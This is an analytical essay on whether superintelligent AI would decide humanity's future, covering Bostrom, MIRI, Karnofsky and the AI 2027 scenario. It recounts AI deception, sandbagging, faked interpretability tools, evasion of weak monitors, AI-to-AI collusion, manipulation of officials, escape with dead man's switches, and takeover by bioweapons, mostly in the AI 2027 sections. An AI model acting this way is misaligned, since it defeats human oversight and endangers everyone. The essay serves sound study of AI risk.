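# Would the goals of superintelligent AI decide humanity's future? The argument from superior capability

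## The claim and the premises it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but writers on AI have argued for decades about what would happen if somebody did. One answer is that the goals of such systems would decide humanity's future.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, claims in its second takeaway that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) "will dictate humanity's future". It predicts that millions of ASIs will quickly carry out tasks that people cannot comprehend, and that they will be "widely deployed" because they are so useful. It also predicts that they will have "superhuman strategy, hacking, weapons development, and more", and concludes that "the goals of these AIs will determine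 the future".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They meant the scenario as a forecast and gave its aim as "predictive accuracy", but cautioned that 2027 was only the single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates fell somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that they wrote down what they thought most likely on the large questions, then filled in details they knew to be improbable, including the AIs' exact goals. They were confident that those goals would decide the future but quite unsure what they would be. The story needed some goal, so they picked one, and Lifland recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

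The argument about goals has the same steps whenever superintelligence arrives, though a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 in a world where it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

No existing system is superintelligent in the sense defined above. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) noted that AI was already surpassing human experts in many fields. The systems of late 2026 are stronger, and they work alone or in teams. CBS News reported in September 2026 that a model OpenAI was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Researchers disagree about how far today's systems are from superintelligence. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS that people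 are close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said today's systems are nowhere near humans in general capability.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied the first half of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The paper opens with his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine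 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and this condition is the paper's only mention of the machine's goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the AI's goals central to the argument. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he reasoned that the first superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and could invent technologies nobody else had, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. He thought it would quite possibly have no rival, and that it could then bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to keep it from its top goal.

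Two years later, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described the political order that might result. He defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A machine could rule such an order, but a democratic world republic could also be a singleton, as could a world of separate societies that had all come to hold the same basic values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

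Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) credits Good with perhaps the first statement of the scenario. Bostrom had already suggested in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up, and that a singleton might form this way. The book devotes a chapter to such a lead, which it calls a decisive strategic advantage and which is large enough for its holder to prevail over all opponents combined. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* summarizes Bostrom's chapter as arguing that a single AI project might pull far enough ahead of the rest to achieve its goals worldwide, "whatever those goals might be".

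*AI 2027*, published in 2025, keeps most of this argument but changes the setting. Bostrom's book focuses on a single project that gets far ahead of the rest of the world. In *AI 2027*, companies, ministries and the armed forces are already using the systems because people wanted their help.

### The four premises

Suppose that someone does build superintelligence. The conclusion then rests on four premises.

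1. Deployment: companies, governments, armed forces and private people use many copies of such systems, almost everywhere.
2. Advantage: superior ability in strategy, hacking, weapons development and other fields lets the systems prevail over people who oppose them.
3. Goals: the systems have lasting goals, and their actions serve those goals.
4. No counterweight: neither humans, nor their institutions, nor other AI systems can stop them.

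A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards across varied circumstances, whether or not the system experiences wanting it. Checkmate is a chess program's goal in this sense, because the program plays towards it from almost any position. The third premise also requires that the goals concern the world at large and persist from one task to the next.

Without Deployment, a superintelligence might be kept in a sealed computer to answer questions. Bostrom suspected in 2003 that this would not contain it, since a system that could only exchange text with its keepers might talk them into releasing it. But an escaped system would start with very little. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, the researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could multiply its productivity 10,000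 times and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. Deployment removes most of that handicap, because customers and governments themselves connect the systems to the networks, factories and weapons that an escaped program would have to seize.

However, wide use alone doesn't give a technology power over decisions, as electric motors show. The argument also needs the premise of advantage, which a careless definition of intelligence can make look truer than it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and assumes that the agents best at achieving goals are the most likely to shape the future. That definition makes the premise close to a tautology. But superintelligence means being better at cognitive tasks, and whether that makes a system better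 at achieving its goals against organised and forewarned opponents is an empirical question.

Advantage has a second gap, because a system can outdo every individual human and still be no match for all of them together. Tegmark's example of superintelligence was a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined, a much higher bar than the usual definition. The argument bridges the gap by appealing to the number of AI systems. *AI 2027* describes millions of them, and Bostrom observed that an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing beyond the hardware.

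Goals determine what all this ability is used for. If each of a million copies did what its own user asked, and nothing carried over to the next task, the future would depend on the users. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a clearly defined top goal would keep it, because changing the goal would make the original one less likely to be achieved. He limited this claim to systems that have such a goal, and he doubted that humans do. The fictional researchers in *AI 2027* have a similar doubt about their own systems. They think the concept of "true goals" is probably a massive oversimplification, but they keep using it because they don't have a better theory.

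The Advantage premise compares the systems with people who have no comparable AI. No counterweight concerns the opposition they would face in practice, which would include people with powerful AI of their own, legislatures and inspectors who might act before any contest began, and possibly other superintelligences. The takeaway refers to "the goals of these AIs" as if millions of systems formed one side, but they would do so only if their goals agreed or they struck a bargain. In a multipolar world, one with several developers or systems of comparable power, conflicting goals could keep every system from fully achieving its own. A decisive strategic advantage takes both Advantage and No counterweight.

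Even if such systems could prevail, they might not try. One member of the 2014 reading group thought the United States might have used its monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945 to dominate the world. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses of land, troops and industry in 1941 and 1942. Either way, the United States did not try. A third member, building on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, suggested that a government with even odds of supremacy or destruction would probably refuse the gamble, while an AI indifferent to risk might accept it. If that is right, a lead too small to be decisive for a state could be decisive for an AI. But the argument then depends on what kind of goals the AI has.

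The claim also depends on whether people would let these systems take control. In *AI 2027*, humans voluntarily hand over autonomy to systems that appear trustworthy. Lifland described the end state as one where people may still formally approve decisions but have little real power. Few people resist on this path, so the systems need much less of an advantage. Generous Deployment can therefore make up for a modest Advantage, and one weak premise doesn't necessarily defeat the argument.

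Even so, the "will" in the takeaway is stronger than the premises can easily support. Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). They could therefore find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. These figures are only illustrative, and the conclusion's true probability could be higher because one premise can make up for the failure of another.

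### Whose goals, and whether they are good

None of the four premises concerns whether the goals are good. *AI 2027* has a catastrophic ending and a hopeful one, and superintelligent systems shape the future in both. The possibility that the goals might be misaligned, meaning different from what developers or users intended, is a separate claim, which *AI 2027* lists as its own takeaway. Bostrom also allowed that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and gave a friendly superintelligent machine as one example. The abstract of *Superintelligence* compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. This dependence exists whether humans protect the gorillas or hunt them.

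This is why people who accept the argument care so much about alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Bostrom wrote in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* that once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, "any attempt to stop it will fail". On this view, humanity will have to live with whatever goals the AI has at that point, so its makers have to get them right beforehand. Someone who rejects the argument sees a misaligned system as a fault, possibly a lethal one, that people can still find and repair.

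Successful alignment would not settle whose intentions the systems served. In a September 2026 post that CBS News quoted, Kokotajlo warned that companies which did manage to control superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". That warning concerns obedient systems, which have goals only in the sense that they steer towards whatever the people controlling them want. One could equally well say that AI goals or human goals decide the future in that case. A more useful test is whether the people in charge could change their minds and have the systems follow.

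### The rival answers

Some critics expect the people whom a powerful AI might attack to keep pace with it, because they would have powerful AI too. Others argue that superior ability does not guarantee power, since a system may outthink everyone and still lack the weapons, money and cooperation it needs to get its way. A third group thinks human goals will decide the future, because the companies or states that own the systems will keep control of them and use them for their own ends. And some think nobody's goals will decide it, because competition among many companies, states and AI systems can lead to outcomes that none of them intended.

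These positions do not follow the usual division between optimists and pessimists. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that the first developer of superintelligence will overpower everyone else. This doctrine combines the belief that superior AI would prevail with the assumption that its operators would stay in control. People who hold what they call the extinction doctrine largely share that belief but reject the assumption. Their third category, the replacement doctrine, includes people who expect AI to do much of the work humans do now without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all others.

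The disagreement seems to be mostly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Opposing guests differed mainly over causes and forecasts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulation much as spam filters screen email, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and existential risk is a broader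 subject than whose goals would prevail, but evidence can shift disputes of this kind.

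## The case that greater ability and numbers would prevail

Two separate arguments support the Advantage premise. The first is that a mind far better than any human's would out-plan and out-invent everyone who opposed it. The second is that AI systems no cleverer than a capable person would also prevail if there were enough of them. Both arguments are about who would win if AI systems turned against people, not why they would do so.

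### Six superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* replaces the vague word "smarter" with six abilities that would help a system take control of the world, which he called cognitive superpowers. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a session of the reading group on his book, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do combined.

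| Superpower | What it consists of | What a system seeking control could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI programs, including its own | More ability of every other kind |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, reached against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
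| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | Wealth to spend on influence, services and hardware |

A system would not need all six at the start, because one ability can supply another. Intelligence amplification does this most directly, because a program that excels at AI research can build whatever skills it lacks, including social ones. In Bostrom's example, a system that excelled only at strategy could manoeuvre AI researchers into concentrating their efforts on it. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that superhuman persuasion could also recruit human AI researchers, and that hacking or profitable work could pay for them. Technology research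 would bring in money too, if the system had a basic grasp of business. The participant thought ordinary human skill at strategy would be enough for all of this.

Bostrom did allow that an AI might for a while have some of these abilities without the others, such as an engineering AI that designed extraordinary machines but was incompetent at everything else. But he suspected that good engineering takes wider skills than it seems to, such as working out what a customer means and getting materials.

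Bostrom assumes a system that can out-hack and out-invent the rest of civilization combined, so there is little doubt that it would win a final contest. The earlier steps are more doubtful, because the system is still catching up and people could still stop it. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI takes over the work of improving itself, hides its growing abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only once it no longer needs secrecy. He stipulated that it would not choose a plan so poor that people today could see why it would fail. That is a fair assumption about a superintelligence, but it also means that no criticism of a particular plan can count against the scenario.

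The main evidence that intelligence brings power is the human species. Bostrom argued that people gained everything from factory farms to hydrogen bombs because their mental faculties are slightly better than those of other animals, so a much larger gap should bring much more power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, replied that far larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that, for all anyone knows, a superintelligence might stand to people as an elephant stands to a mouse. A comment in the reading group attributed human success instead to the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. AI systems would probably have more of that ability than people do, since they could share what one copy learned with all the others. If the comment is right, their advantage would come more from sharing knowledge than from the intelligence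 of any single system.

### A nation of fast thinkers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for two decades. In "We'd Lose", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they conclude that humans would lose to superintelligent AIs. The chapter's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such AIs "a dicey affair". *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another of the book's supplements, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for an AI to prevail, since groups of humans have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning.

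Speed could be one such dimension. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal human speed. Every week, they would get through about 190 years of thinking. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat humanity through better technology, as a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

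Thinking is only one input to technology, as MIRI concedes. A car that goes 100 times faster doesn't make a trip to the supermarket 100 times quicker, because the traffic and queues are the same. Experiments also take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI answers that good planners need fewer experiments. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because testing is cheap, while space probe designers plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. Every test would be slow to a very fast mind, so it would work like the probe designers. It would also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run through experiments much faster than anything built on a human scale. How much time this would save is an empirical question, and the 190 years of thought a week would not necessarily produce 190 years of inventions.

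MIRI also expects little delay between the first AI that can do a task at all and one that does it far better than any human. Its best example is Go, where programs went in about a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. Chess fits the pattern badly, since about thirty years passed between the first programs that entered human tournaments and Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. If AI improves at science and strategy as gradually as it did at chess, the first superintelligence will arrive in a world already full of slightly weaker AI, and its opponents will be less outmatched than an eleventh-century army facing a modern one. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle.

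### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best-known illustration of the argument also comes from chess. Anyone who plays Stockfish, the top chess program, can predict that they will lose but not which moves Stockfish will make, because a person who could predict every move could play as well as Stockfish. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks his audience to think of the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. On this view, the argument does not depend on anyone being able to say how a superintelligence would win, and finding the flaw in a proposed plan refutes only a plan that a human thought of.

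People can predict the winner in chess because they have a long record of results. Players have Elo ratings, calculated from past games, and a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and gave Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549. That gap of 2449 points gives titotal an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody has ratings like these for humanity and a superintelligence. Bostrom similarly argued that if someone could show that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, people would still not know what it could do.

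Chess also gives both players equal material, whereas a new AI would start with far less than its opponents. To test how much this matters, titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played again. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost one game in ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual point values, the human starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. Once both sides have exchanged their bishops and knights, the score is 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish has few pieces left to set traps with. Removing two bishops made the games about even. Removing a rook helped much less, and titotal needed around 50 games to win one.

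By the standard point count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of its opponent's lead. Much of humanity's advantage over a new AI, such as its armies and factories, would similarly be no help until people knew they had an opponent.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued that the details of a fight with a superior opponent don't matter because the weaker side cannot expect to win. The queen games show that this is not always true. They don't show how large a lead people would need, but titotal thought it would have to be far more than 30 percent, since human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

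Stockfish is also a poor guide to how well a stronger player can do from behind, because it looks for the best move against the best defence. Leela, a rival program, has versions made for games in which it starts with fewer pieces. Lichess, a chess website, explains that Leela constantly tries to exploit human play and avoids exchanges even when this objectively worsens its position. Avoiding exchanges would hinder the method that beat Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody who began with an extra rook won with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and that some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela typically reduced the lead gradually until one serious mistake made the game close. An amateur would probably need more than an extra queen to beat it. The lead people need therefore depends partly on how well their opponent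 can exploit human mistakes, and a superintelligence could presumably do this very well.

The fixed rules of chess matter too. Morris reported in *Sore loser* (2025) that when researchers set AI models to play against Stockfish, some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated by using Stockfish to win. MIRI thinks the lack of rules in real life favours the superintelligence, because people could anticipate a hundred lines of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. However, the models that cheated were the weaker players. A person losing to Stockfish can also go outside the rules by closing the laptop. More options help whichever side finds the good ones, which may not be the side that plays better by the rules.

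Finally, chess players can see the whole board, while real opponents can hide things. MIRI expects a superintelligence to conceal its abilities until it can strike decisively. A reader of titotal's post therefore objected that catching a rogue AI early, while people still have their extra queen, itself depends on intelligence. But secrecy would also hinder the AI, which would have to guess who was watching and how they would respond, and could not practise by losing thousands of games first. MIRI replies that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. That is true if the failures go unnoticed, but each one that people detect gives them a reason to look for other attempts.

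### Winning by numbers

The argument from numbers is meant to hold even if AI never becomes much cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky set it out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He took Bostrom's case seriously but thought the danger did not depend on it. He imagined an AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

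Karnofsky's calculation relies on the fact that developers train a model once, with an enormous amount of computation, and can then run each copy with comparatively little. He based his figures on the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation.

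- Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
- The computation that went into training could therefore run copies for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds in total.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years.

Whoever trained the system could thus use the same amount of computation to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put that at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1. They could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, until there were billions of them.

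These estimates of computing needs are now old, and the result depends heavily on them. Karnofsky chose values that fitted an arrival around 2036, and noted that the report's central assumptions would have given an even larger population. If human-level AI takes less computation to train, it could arrive sooner, but the first population would be smaller unless each copy also takes less computation to run. In *AI 2027*, the leading company builds datacentres that can train a model with 10^28 FLOP. If each copy needed as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, that amount would run only about 3 million copies for a year.

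*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines fewer copies than Karnofsky does, but they are faster and more capable. In September 2027 of the scenario, an AI company runs 300,000 copies of its newest model at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year's worth of thinking every week. Together they do about as much thinking as 15 million people working full time (300,000 × 50). That is a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure, but each copy is better at AI research than any human.

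Even so, all this labour speeds up the company's algorithmic research only about 50-fold, because the copies don't have enough computing power for their experiments. Extra workers add less and less once research is limited by something other than labour. Earlier in the scenario, in March 2027, 200,000 copies of the previous model do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times faster.

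Many of the 5 billion workers in Karnofsky's comparison do physical work, such as growing food and putting up buildings, which a program without a body can't take over directly. On the other hand, the copies might all have the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, which few people have. Comparing head counts therefore overstates how much physical work the copies could do and understates how much skilled desk work they could do.

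### Bodies, off switches and warning signs

Karnofsky expected readers to object that such AIs would have no bodies. He asked them to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thought people should worry about them, because they could recruit allies on Earth, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money to buy whatever else they needed.

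People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky granted that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would need at least one place to run safely. A human ally might rent the property and the machines, so that on paper everything belonged to a person. Or the AIs might exploit security holes in the servers of the company running them, and appear to still be doing their jobs. Such a base could eventually become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

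He thought keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because it would leave a lot of computing power idle. A single escaped system could hack into some of it, copy itself and earn the money to rent more. He borrowed the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky expected warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing or lying, but he doubted that the world would stop using AI because of them. He compared the situation to a revolution. People who oppose a government mostly avoid hopeless attacks on it, then suddenly start fighting when they see a chance to act together and win. AI systems might likewise behave well while they were too weak to succeed.

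Karnofsky presented these scenarios as speculative examples. They are weakest in explaining what other AI systems would be doing in the meantime. A company that suspected that something was hidden on its servers would presumably use other AIs to check them. Karnofsky answers that those AIs might be part of the plot. He similarly tells people who expect a balance of power among many companies and governments that, if the AIs are willing to coordinate against humans, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

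The argument from numbers depends on far more coordination than the argument from quality. A single superintelligence could act alone, whereas 300 million systems of human ability would have to agree on an aim, keep it secret and trust one another to act. Karnofsky began by assuming this coordination, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people kept designing AIs that worked together to overthrow humanity. If such AIs had either the abilities Bostrom described or the numbers Karnofsky calculated, they could well win. But neither the abilities nor the numbers give AI systems a reason to seek power over people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, three philosophers who reviewed the arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, treat the reasons AI systems might seek power separately from the reasons they might obtain it.

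## How wide deployment could turn into control

Bostrom and Karnofsky asked who would win if AI systems turned against people. In *AI 2027* there is hardly a contest, because people have already handed the AI one responsibility after another as it does good work. By the time it uses force, nobody is in a position to resist. This happens in the "race" ending, one of two that the AI Futures Project wrote and the one it found more plausible.

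### The vote and the successor

The ending begins with a decision in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on its model Agent-4 for almost all of its AI research, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its workings, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The evidence is circumstantial, and the probes also raise false alarms.

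A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. They worry that a pause would give China the lead, and they vote 6–4 to keep using it. (In the other ending, they vote 6–4 to slow down, and people keep control.) OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs without changing its goals.

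Agent-4's main job is to design its own replacement, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's written principles, but Agent-4 secretly designs it to make the world safe for Agent-4 instead. That goal is vague because Agent-4 has conflicting drives and hasn't worked out which it would keep on reflection. About ten human alignment researchers, helped by older models, are supposed to catch this, while 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at 60 times human speed. When the researchers ask Agent-4 to explain its work, it says the work is too complicated for humans to understand, which is partly true.

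Agent-5 then produces the evidence that people use to judge it. It builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Older models still monitor Agent-5, but it is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less capable monitor. As a result, Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, though it is far too weak for the job.

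### From adviser to manager

In AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's staff learn to take an AI's advice before Agent-5 exists. In mid-2027, Agent-3 suggests how to divide the company's resources and handle its relations with the government. The staff are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as its short-term advice turns out well. Such a record is good evidence about decisions whose results appear within weeks, but much weaker evidence about a plan that will take years to unfold, especially if the adviser has a reason to behave well in the meantime.

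In November the committee lets Agent-5 develop products, lobby the government and work with the military on weapons research and cyberattacks. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Agent-5 begins to slant its advice and arrange favours between politicians. Losing it would be as disabling for its users as working without a laptop, and they would feel abandoned by their best friend.

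Competition with China justifies each new grant of authority. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If full automation by superintelligence made an economy grow by 50 percent a year, and a half-hearted version by 25 percent, a country that automated fully would have about twice the output of a half-hearted rival four years after they started level ((1.5/1.25)⁴ ≈ 2.07). Alexander calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide" when a rival is also close to superintelligence. He expects investors to provide the money just as readily, because anyone offered a stake in a superintelligence would take it.

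This reasoning assumes that the rival won't stop. In *AI 2027*, China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" in November 2027 in exchange for a treaty to pause, partly because his experts have made him fear misalignment. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning, and he agrees with them. At that point the race no longer forces either side to continue, and the outcome depends on leaders who would rather win than make a deal. Such leaders are easy to imagine. Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he didn't know whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause as well.

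OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can counter them. DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and an AI plans everything. At first people do the building, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

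In 2029 America and China, both heavily armed, accept a peace agreement that their AIs have proposed. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will want the two countries to flourish. It actually serves the two AIs, which had already agreed to support each other against humans. Consensus-1 has no rival and gets permission to build factories almost anywhere. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

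### Control ends before the violence starts

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. The killing comes about two and a half years later. If takeover means AI systems gaining control that humans can no longer reverse, it has happened by the start of 2028, before the first economic zone exists, although the chapter titled "Takeover" covers 2030.

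In the scenario, people still have the physical advantage in December 2027. They hold the nuclear weapons and run the factories, and they could probably still "pull the plug" if Agent-5 attempted a coup, which is why it doesn't attempt one. But the officials who could order a shutdown rely on Agent-5 for much of what they know, and they are pleased with it. People who distrust it have little evidence to show these officials. The predicted loss of control therefore depends on what people would choose to do, which is harder to predict than what they would be able to do. A scandal or an election in 2028 could bring in officials who felt differently. The scenario rules this out by making Agent-5 very good at predicting which evidence would alarm people and hiding it from them.

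In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan asked Eli Lifland why a superintelligence would wait two years before acting. Lifland said that waiting a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually gather in space. It would use the time to build an industrial base that could run without people. He admitted that he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing, and that it might seem odd for the AI to be so sure of its control and so unsure of its supplies. But an AI could be confident that people would obey it and still need them to keep the power stations running.

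Agent-5 succeeds politically through ordinary lobbying and office politics. The AI Futures Project writes that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. The project isn't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and the plot doesn't involve anything like that. In its summary, the project credits Agent-5's superhuman persuasion with making the rollout go smoothly, but adds that people wanted to deploy it anyway.

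However, this reduces only the political skill an AI would need. No corporate lobbyist has the internal messages of the leading AI company, hundreds of thousands of colleagues who share a memory, or the ability to fake the test that would expose them. A lobbyist's clients can also get a second opinion from someone who wants something different, whereas in Washington nearly everyone important is asking copies of the same system. An AI with only a lobbyist's charm could follow this path if its advice were valuable and people couldn't check its motives, but it would still need superhuman ability in AI research to keep them from checking.

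### Why the AI stays inside the company

In many older stories about AI takeover, the AI escapes first, but Agent-4 never tries to escape. Lifland credited Daniel Kokotajlo with this idea and explained it in the interview, which AXRP released in August 2026.

Computing power is part of the explanation. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, and an escaped AI could take over only a limited number of others without anyone noticing, so the models still inside the companies would improve faster and overtake it. An AI that escaped would also lose the trust people had placed in it. The more widely it spread, the more likely it would be to be detected, and people who knew a hostile AI was loose could unite against it.

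Lifland put most weight on access to decision-makers. An AI that stays at its company can expect the company to rely on it for strategy, perhaps for almost every major decision within months. It can expect senior officials to rely on it too, once they see how much more productive its users are. He summed up the plan as "you take over the company and then you take over the government". An escaped AI might make deals with outsiders, but it would start from a much weaker position.

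All this depends on the AI being able to pass on its goals. A company replaces its models every few months, so an AI that didn't escape and couldn't shape its successor would be retired. Lifland thought this might be the strongest case for escaping, because such an AI would have little to lose. He accepted that if people find alignment hard, AIs may too. But he guessed that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much high-quality thought into the problem as the human researchers do, and he suggested that copying goals an AI already has might be easier than instilling different ones. Nobody has tested either idea on systems like these. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project gives two more reasons an AI might escape. A company in a hurry might respond with ineffective fixes, and copies outside the company's datacentres could act without waiting for human approval.

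MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's opinion, not the institute's, predicts that Agent-4 would escape. The researcher points out that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might vote to shut it down. It would therefore take control of the machines it ran on, send copies elsewhere and set up dead man's switches, which would trigger some retaliation if the company turned it off. If the company exposed it, it could campaign for legal personhood and offer its services to countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia in exchange for a home. Lifland's argument doesn't rule out an escape, because an AI can send out a copy and keep working. Whether sending one is worth the risk of discovery depends on how closely people are watching the AI and how likely they seem to shut it down.

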